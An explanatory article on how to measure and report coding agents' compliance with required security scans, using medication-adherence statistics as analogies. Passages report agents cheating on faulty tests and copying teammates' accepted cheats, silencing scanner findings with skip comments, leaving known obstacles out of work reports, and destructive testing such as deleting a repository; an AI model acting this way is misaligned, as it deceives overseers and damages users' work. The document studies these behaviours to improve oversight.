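Following a rule can also be associated with a worse outcome. The prompt told the career agent to get participants to settle on a goal, an obstacle and a plan. Participants it pressed more often to decide reported more doubt about their careers afterwards. But the agent usually asked again when someone hesitated, so indecisive people were pressed more often and might have ended up with more doubt anyway.

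### The patients who took their placebo

The Coronary Drug Project is a famous medical example of compliance and outcomes sharing a cause. It enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and compared several drugs with a placebo. One of the drugs, clofibrate, made little difference. According to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, 20.0% of the men assigned to it died within five years, compared with 20.9% of those assigned to the placebo. About a third of each group took less than 80% of their medicine, which raised the question of whether clofibrate had helped the men who actually took it.

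A 1980 analysis of the Coronary Drug Project showed that comparing men who took the drug faithfully with men who did not could not establish whether it worked, because men who took their placebo faithfully also lived longer than men who did not. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) reports a difference in five-year survival of 10.9 percentage points between the two placebo groups before its own adjustments. The placebo contained no active drug, so healthier or more careful men were probably more likely both to take their capsules and to survive.

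Other trials have found the same pattern. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites research that linked taking a placebo as directed to fewer road and workplace accidents, which a placebo cannot prevent. It also describes a study in which women who took less than 80% of their placebo had twice the rate of hip fractures and a 56% higher death rate.

Murray and Hernán showed that adjustments based on detailed records can remove most of the difference. They adjusted for the men's health and habits at the start, and for changes in their health during the trial. The second adjustment matters because a man may stop taking his capsules when his heart disease gets worse, and then die of the disease. Their method gives extra weight to men whose behaviour was unusual for their condition. If only one in four men with worsening disease kept taking the capsules, each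 of them would count as four.

In their first reanalysis, the gap fell from 10.9 points to 2.5 (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 7.0). The main estimate in the 2018 paper was 0.01 points, but its interval of −12.2 to 13.2 includes the original gap. The first result is therefore the stronger evidence that the difference came mostly from the patients rather than the placebo.

Comparing compliant with non-compliant agent sessions has the same flaw. In the invented example below, the scan has no effect, but agents scan more often on easy tasks and also make fewer mistakes on them.

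| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with the required scans | 540 | 120 | 660 |
| Of these, delivered a flaw | 27 (5%) | 30 (25%) | 57 (9%) |
| Sessions without them | 60 | 280 | 340 |
| Of these, delivered a flaw | 3 (5%) | 70 (25%) | 73 (21%) |

Across all tasks, sessions without the scans are more than twice as likely to deliver a flaw, but there is no difference within each kind of task. An analyst who knows which tasks were hard can correct the comparison, but some causes of bias appear only during the work. For example, an agent that gets stuck may fill its context with failed attempts, lose the checking rule and deliver bad code. The bias can also make scanned code look worse than unscanned code, if agents scan most often when they see signs of a flaw.

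A dummy scanner that always reports no findings could serve as a placebo on test projects. If the code is still better in sessions where the agent consistently calls the scanner than in sessions where it doesn't, the scan results can't be the reason.

### What happens when researchers assign the checks

An experiment avoids the problem if the researcher decides which runs receive a checking instruction and compares all of those runs with all of the others. Zhang and colleagues did this with 17 designs, using seven models on Terminal-Bench and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects. Without these designs, the agents solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. For each type of design, the table shows the range of average gains in percentage points and the cost as a multiple of the ordinary cost.

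| Type of design | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain | Terminal-Bench cost | SWE-bench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instruction (2 designs) | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminder during the work (3) | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gate (8) | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.60–1.76 if the gate rejects the work | 1.48–1.56 if the gate rejects the work |
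| Independent review (4) | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

In the independent reviews, a separate model read the task, inspected the agent's changes and ran its own tests. It could not edit the work, so it sent its findings back to the agent. These reviews gave the most consistent gains. On SWE-bench, the best completion gate did almost as well as the best review but cost about 50% more than an ordinary run. The review was cheaper partly because the reviewer model cost less per token than six of the seven agents.

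The averages combine very different results from different models. One form of review raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's SWE-bench score by 16.1 points and lowered GLM-5.2's by 3.4. With about 30 tasks and three attempts at each, one extra success changes a model's score by about one point, so small gains and losses may be due to chance.

More checking did not reliably mean more success. GLM-5.2 made a recognised check after 72% of the reminders that followed an edit and looked like user messages. This was the highest share of any model, and its Terminal-Bench score rose by 4.8 points. Qwen3.8-Max made a recognised check after 60% of such reminders, and its score rose by 13.3 points.

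Even in an experiment, some agents ignore the instruction, which dilutes its measured effect. Researchers can correct for this under certain assumptions. Suppose an instruction raises the share of sessions with a scan from 10% to 70%, and lowers the share that deliver a flaw from 20% to 17%. If the instruction affects flaws only through the scan, and never causes an agent to skip one, the whole improvement comes from the 60% of sessions in which it led to a scan:

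(20% − 17%) / (70% − 10%) = 3/60 = 5 percentage points

Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect. The first assumption is doubtful for agents. In the Terminal-Bench runs with reminders, agents produced 14–25% less output on average, so the reminders changed how they worked as well as whether they checked.

### Checks that tested the wrong thing

A completed check can miss the requirement that matters. In one Terminal-Bench run, Kimi-K2.7-Code had to keep the lines of a document from running past the margin by replacing words only with synonyms from a permitted list. After a reminder, it compiled the document, found no overflow warnings and finished. It failed because some of the replacements were not on the list.

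DeepSeek V4-Flash had to make a database query run nearly as fast as a reference solution, with a limit of 0.64 seconds. It cut the time from about four minutes to 0.82 seconds and confirmed that the output was unchanged. A log would show that the model checked both the speed and the output, even though the query was still too slow to meet the requirement.

Testing can also damage the work. In a task to set up a website that updates from a code repository, Kimi-K2.7-Code responded to a completion gate by running tests that added text to the live pages. It left the text there and failed the task. On the same task, Qwen3.7-Max deleted the repository to prepare for another test, and this also removed the script that updated the site. Both models passed in the runs without these designs.

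Independent review can catch faults that an agent's own tests miss. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern for dates in a log. The pattern passed all 39 of the agent's own tests but failed the task because it missed dates that came before an IP address. In another run, a reviewer tested that order and found the fault, and the agent fixed it. Zhang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often each problem occurs.

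All these coding experiments measured whether the software did what the task required, not whether it was safe. An agent could pass while leaving a password in the code, and removing the password after a scan would not improve its score. To measure the effect on safety, researchers would have to assign the security scan in the same way and count the flaws in the delivered code, for instance by planting faults and checking how many remain.

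### When the harness runs the check

If the harness runs the scan after every edit, the compliance rate no longer measures the agent's behavior. The useful measures are then how much of the work is scanned and whether the agent acts on the findings.

Let p be the share of flawed edits that are scanned, d the share of the flaws in those edits that the scan detects, and r the share of detected flaws that the agent repairs. The share of all flaws removed is p × d × r.

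| | Flawed edits scanned (p) | Flaws detected (d) | Detected flaws repaired (r) | Flaws removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs the scan | 70% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Harness runs the scan | 85% | 90% | 60% | 46% |

In this invented case, enforcement leads to more scans but fewer repaired flaws, because the agent more often ignores results it did not request. If the agent repaired the same share of detected flaws either way, enforcement would lead to more repairs. A company therefore needs to measure repairs as well as scans, before and after it introduces enforcement.

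Because some edits bypass the hook, measuring p requires an independent count of the work, like the file recorder in the previous section.

Measuring r is harder because an agent can respond to a finding without repairing the defect. On Terminal-Bench, agents changed files in 86–96% of the runs in which a gate rejected their work through a user message, and in 38–66% of the runs in which a gate only prompted them to inspect their changes. Some of those changes may have fixed nothing. In one reviewed run, the reviewer confirmed a real defect, but GLM-5.2 reached its 45-minute limit before repairing it. An agent can also remove a finding by adding a comment that makes the scanner skip that line. Rescanning the delivered code with such exemptions switched off would reveal this.

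The agent's closing message is a poor record of unresolved findings. According to the system card highlights that Mowshowitz relays, GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their work reports. The harness should therefore keep its own list of unresolved findings and check it against the code the agent delivers.

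## How should a compliance figure be calculated and reported?

The same fleet of agents can have a raw call ratio of 90%, a matched compliance rate of 70%, and a rate of 51–60% after allowing for unlogged work. Anyone who publishes one of these figures should therefore show the calculation. The table gives it in seven steps, assuming that the rule requires a scan before the next edit and that an analyst opened the results of 200 randomly chosen matched scans.

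| Step | What the analyst does | Result for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the rule | States which events need a check, by when, and with what exceptions | Scan each edit before the next one |
| 2. List the check opportunities | Counts them in the work log, without using the check log | 10,000 edits |
| 3. Link the checks | Matches each call to the edit it scanned | 7,000 edits with a matching scan |
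| 4. Apply the timing rule | Removes scans that missed the deadline | All 7,000 were on time: 70% |
| 5. Test a sample | Opens the stored results of 200 matched scans | 180 finished properly: 70% × 90% = 63% |
| 6. Estimate the missing work | Compares the work log with an independent record | 12,500 to 13,700 edits in total |
| 7. Report a range | Combines the least and most favourable assumptions | 43–56% |

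Since 180 of the 200 results were good, probably between 85% and 93% of all matched scans finished properly. The lower end of the compliance range is 85% of the matched scans divided by the higher estimate of total edits (5,950/13,700). The upper end is 93% of the matched scans plus the 500 scans from unlogged sessions, divided by the lower estimate of total edits (7,010/12,500). Both ends assume that no calls are missing from the check log and that none of the 1,500 duplicates scanned an unlogged edit.

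Analysts should define the compliance figure before they see the data, because otherwise they can choose the definition that gives the best result. To guard against this, Vaid (2026) committed a written protocol before each of the 17 experiments on cheating by AI agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each protocol fixed the main outcome, the sample size and the analysis code.

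The sample in step 5 should also include some edits that appear to have no scan, because the check log may have lost a call. Vaid's procedure is a good example to follow. A program flagged possible cheating, and then language models that were not told the experimental condition reviewed every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest. The models confirmed only 78% of the flags in the first experiment, but at least 99% in the next six experiments, after Vaid had revised the program.

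### Averaging over edits or over sessions

Suppose an agent works in nine short sessions of ten edits each and one long session of 110 edits. It checks nine edits in each short session and 22 in the long one.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All edits pooled | 103/200 | 51.5% |
| Average of the session rates | (9 × 90% + 20%)/10 | 83% |
| Median session rate | Middle of the ten rates | 90% |

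Pooling gives the long session more than half the weight, while averaging the session rates gives it a tenth. The pooled rate is better for a company that wants to know how much of its code went unchecked. The average describes what a user can expect from a random session. The median session rate would still be 90% if the agent had checked nothing in the long session.

*Summary Measures of Adherence Using Pill Counts in Two HIV Prevention Trials* (Baisley, Baeten and colleagues, 2013) shows how much this choice can matter. The trials tested whether acyclovir, a herpes drug, also prevents HIV infection. One enrolled 1,305 women in Mwanza, Tanzania, and the other, HPTN 039, enrolled 3,277 women and men in five countries. Participants were due to take two tablets a day, and clinicians counted the tablets they brought back. When participants returned no tablets, or so few that they seemed to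 have taken more than 105% of their doses, the researchers classed adherence as unknown and either excluded those periods or assumed 70% adherence.

| Summary | Mwanza, unknown excluded | Mwanza, unknown set to 70% | HPTN 039, unknown excluded | HPTN 039, unknown set to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median over visits | 95% | 90% | 99% | 97% |
| Median over participants | 89% | 83% | 95% | 91% |
| All tablets taken, divided by all tablets due | 86% | 82% | 92% | 88% |
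| Participants who took at least 90% | 48% | 27% | 73% | 54% |

In Mwanza, the median over visits was 95% even though fewer than half of the participants took at least 90% of their tablets. The two trials also have similar medians, despite the large difference between them in the last row. Baisley and colleagues concluded that medians are not very informative and recommended reporting total tablets taken, which corresponds to the pooled rate for agents.

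Giving each participant equal weight, instead of each visit, lowered the Mwanza median from 95% to 89%. Participants who attended more visits also took more of their tablets, so counting visits gave those participants more weight. Agents may show the opposite pattern, because an agent is more likely to lose the checking rule in a long session. In that case, the pooled rate will be lower than the average of the session rates, as in the ten-session example.

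### Counts above 100%

Tablet counts implied that participants had taken more than 105% of their doses at 19% of visits in Mwanza and 11% in HPTN 039. About two-thirds of participants had at least one such count. The median excess in Mwanza was 28 tablets, which is probably too many to have been dropped or taken twice by mistake.

Baisley and colleagues used the placebo groups to test whether these participants had taken the missing tablets. Acyclovir reduces herpes activity, so people who take it should have fewer signs of the virus than people on placebo. The reduction was largest after counts of 90–105%, and about equally small after counts below 90% and above 105%. Participants with counts above 105% had therefore probably thrown away many of the missing tablets, and the researchers suggest treating such periods as low adherence. They caution that this may not hold outside settings like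 those of the trials, most of which had few resources.

For agents, linking calls to edits usually shows what the extra calls did, so the analyst has less to guess. Some sessions may still be impossible to link if, for example, the scanner recorded no session identifier. An analyst should report the number of these sessions and calculate the rate under more than one assumption about them. In Mwanza, the share of participants who took at least 90% of their tablets was 18% assuming 10% adherence in the unknown periods, and 56% assuming 100%.

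### Why edits in one session are not independent

The fleet's 70% is a complete count of one month's logged edits, so as a description of that month it has no sampling error. A company that wants to predict next month's rate or compare two agents has to treat the month as a sample. Suppose the 10,000 edits came from 200 sessions of 50 edits each. If every edit were independent of the others, the 95% margin of error, which is the usual allowance for chance on either side of an estimate, would be:

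1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/10,000) = 0.9 percentage points

Edits in the same session share a task, a prompt and a context. If the harness drops the rule after edit 20, the agent may skip the next 30 checks for that one reason. Those 30 omissions are much weaker evidence about the agent than 30 omissions in 30 separate sessions would be.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this dependence as the share of the total variation in an outcome that comes from differences between sessions. It is 0 when edits in the same session are no more alike than edits in different sessions, and 1 when the agent checks either every edit in a session or none.

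The design effect is the variance of an estimate from clustered data divided by its variance from the same number of independent observations, as *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* defines it. If each session has m edits and ρ is 0.3, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7

The margin of error grows by a factor of about 4 (the square root of 15.7), from 0.9 to 3.6 points. The effective sample size is 10,000 divided by 15.7, so these edits carry about as much information as 637 independent ones.

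An analyst can get the same margin from the session rates alone. In this example, the session rates would have a standard deviation of about 26 points, compared with 6.5 points if edits were independent. Dividing 26 by the square root of 200 and multiplying by 1.96 gives 3.6 points. When sessions differ in length, a cluster bootstrap is safer. The analyst draws whole sessions at random, with replacement, recalculates the pooled rate, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies.

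The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and existing studies offer only rough guidance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 among agents' repeated attempts at the same benchmark question, with up to 64 attempts per question. Successive edits in one session may be more or less alike than those attempts.

The correlation can also differ between procedures in the same place. *Prevention of Malaria in Pregnancy with Intermittent Preventive Treatment* found that staff at health facilities in Mali watched 33.1% of pregnant women take their malaria tablets, and that this practice varied greatly by facility (ρ = 0.353, design effect 21). Whether women received any tablets during the consultation varied much less (ρ = 0.033, design effect 2.9). A company should therefore estimate ρ separately for each required check.

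Clustering can change a conclusion even when ρ is small. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in agents' stored notes, made 360 runs on 36 facts, with a correlation of only 0.077. One difference was just significant when the runs were treated as independent. After a design-effect correction, its interval was −0.03 to 0.23, which includes zero. The paper based its verdict on a cluster bootstrap and described the question as only just decided.

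Adding sessions improves an estimate more than making each session longer. If the fleet's 10,000 edits came from 400 sessions of 25, the design effect would be 8.2 and the margin of error would be 2.6 points instead of 3.6.

### When one agent's conduct affects another's

Sessions may not be independent of each other either. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report any problem they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

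In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% when it held only honest work. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw a teammate's cheat still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The team and network comparisons are weaker evidence of copying than other experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw by planting the record. In one of these, 96% of agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but only 68% did so when an added line said an audit had reversed the acceptance.

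Skipping a scan is different from cheating on a faulty test, so these rates can't be applied to required checks. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But the experiments show how a shared record can make agents behave alike. An agent that reads a teammate's accepted commits may learn that nobody on the team runs the scanner.

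If sessions within a team are correlated, the team is the right unit for calculating the margin of error. Suppose the fleet's 200 sessions belong to 20 teams of ten. If sessions were independent, team compliance rates would have a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the margin would stay at 3.6 points. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the margin is about 7 points. Adding sessions from the same teams would narrow the margin only slightly. Vaid's network experiment involved thousands of agents but had little power to compare two network layouts, probably because there were only 12 networks.

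### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Some rates come from a language model that reads transcripts, as in Transluce's study of monitor evasion. Two numbers describe such a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of other sessions that it correctly leaves unflagged. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which has the same form as the earlier corrections for planted faults and linking errors, uses both to estimate the true rate:

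true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 2% of sessions for evading a required check. The estimated true evasion rate is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or about 1.1%. Of 10,000 sessions, about 112 contain evasion. The judge correctly flags 101 of these and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,888, so nearly half of its 200 flags are false.

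The result depends heavily on the specificity. At 99.5% the estimate would be 1.7%, at 98% it would be zero, and at 97% it would be negative. A negative estimate means the accuracy figures don't fit the data, perhaps because they come from too few labelled cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates were negative, and one specificity figure was based on three labels.

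Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. A rapid test found HIV in 5.3% of 225 pregnant women, and correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimate to 2.4%. The corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data could not rule out a rate near zero or a much higher one. The test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

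The margin must therefore include uncertainty about the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a formula for this and advises labelling more of whichever kind of case contributes most to the uncertainty. When misconduct is rare, those are usually the innocent sessions. If people label 100 sessions with evasion and 100 without, the margin around the 1.1% is roughly 2.2 percentage points. Labelling 1,000 innocent sessions instead of 100 reduces it to about 0.8 points.

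A judge's accuracy measured on one agent may not apply to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which a correction estimated on a different model made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. The correction also fails if the judge cannot detect the problem at all. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent whose automatic gate flagged none of 100 conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate did not use the judge's quality scores, so the absence of flags gave no information about the number of defects.

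An analyst can correct for the judge's errors and for clustering at the same time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this by repeatedly resampling whole papers, each time drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity from their likely ranges and applying the correction. For agents, the analyst would resample sessions or teams instead of papers.

### A reporting checklist

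Medical researchers have a standard for reporting medication adherence. De Geest, Zullig and colleagues (2018) developed the *ESPACOMP Medication Adherence Reporting Guideline (EMERGE)* from a literature review and two rounds of surveys with international experts. It has four minimum criteria and 17 further items. The checklist below adapts the four minimum criteria first, then the further items most relevant to agents.

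| EMERGE asks for | Report for a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Phase of adherence | Whether the figure covers starting, keeping up or stopping the checks |
| Working definition | The rule's wording, the check opportunities, deadline, unit and exceptions |
| Measurement method and its accuracy | The records used, linking errors, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity |
| Results for each phase | The counts behind every percentage |
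| Setting | The model, harness version, time limit and place of the rule in the prompt |
| Adherence as a condition of entry | Whether the analyst selected sessions by how well the agent complied |
| Effect of measurement on behaviour | Whether the prompt mentioned the log or a test |
| Statistical method | How the margin allows for sessions and teams |
| Non-participation and dropout | Work-log coverage, and how the analyst treated crashed sessions |

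The setting belongs on the list because a rate describes one configuration of an agent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) varied the information, time and model available to agents on four scientific tasks. These choices affected the results, but about 54% of the variation in scores was between runs of the same configuration. A report should therefore also give the number of runs.

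*Patterns of metformin monotherapy discontinuation and reinitiation*, a diabetes study, rejected EMERGE's three phases because they do not cover patients who stop and later start again. By one definition, the agent in the 20-edit session also stopped and restarted, so a report should state how long a gap must be to count as stopping and how often the agent resumed.

Publishing a guideline does not ensure that researchers use it. *Medication adherence during the run‐in phase of clinical trials* reviewed the trial periods in which researchers test whether patients take their medicine before the main study begins. None of the reports met two of EMERGE's four minimum criteria. A shorter format may be easier to adopt, and Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao suggest a minimum set that fits in one paragraph. For the fleet, it might read:

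> Agents had to scan each edit before making the next one. We estimate that 43–56% of the month's edits had a timely scan that finished. The work log contained 10,000 edits from 200 sessions, an estimated 73–80% of the month's edits. Of the logged edits, 7,000 had a timely scan, and 180 of 200 sampled scans had finished. All sessions used the same model and harness version, and the prompt did not mention the log.

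### One score or several

A single score makes it easy to compare many agents or set a minimum standard for deployment. If a company fixes the formula in advance, it also can't publish whichever of several figures looks best. But a score that averages different measures can hide a serious failure. In this invented example, two agents have the same average.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
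| Logged edits with a timely check | 90% | 60% |
| Edits made on top of no more than three unchecked edits | 95% | 80% |
| Sampled timely checks proven to have run | 40% | 95% |
| Work-log coverage | 95% | 85% |
| Average of the four | 80% | 80% |

Most of agent A's checks never ran properly, so only 36% (90% × 40%) of its logged edits had a proven, timely check, compared with 57% for agent B. Giving proven execution more weight would put agent B ahead, but the data can't determine the right weight.

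Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao describe a similar problem with adherence questionnaires, whose combined scores mix the number of tablets taken with patients' beliefs and difficulties. Zhang, Wang and Lei did not combine their results into one detection rate because some were counts of recurring patterns, some of individual defects and others of conversations.

Multiplying the shares for timely checks, proven execution and coverage gives a more meaningful single figure than averaging them. The product is the share of all edits that had a proven, timely check, assuming the agent checked none of the unlogged edits. It is 34% for agent A and 48% for agent B. Waiting time needs its own figure because a long wait is a different kind of failure from a missing check.

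The product is suitable as a headline figure if the separate measures appear beside it, because readers need them to see what to repair and why the headline changed. A low timely rate may call for a reminder, low proven execution for a repair to the scanner, and low coverage for better logging. For the fleet, the product is 50% (70% × 90% × 80%). If the log began to include scans that it used to miss, raising coverage from 80% to 95% while the other two shares stayed the same, the product would rise to 60% even if the agents worked as before.
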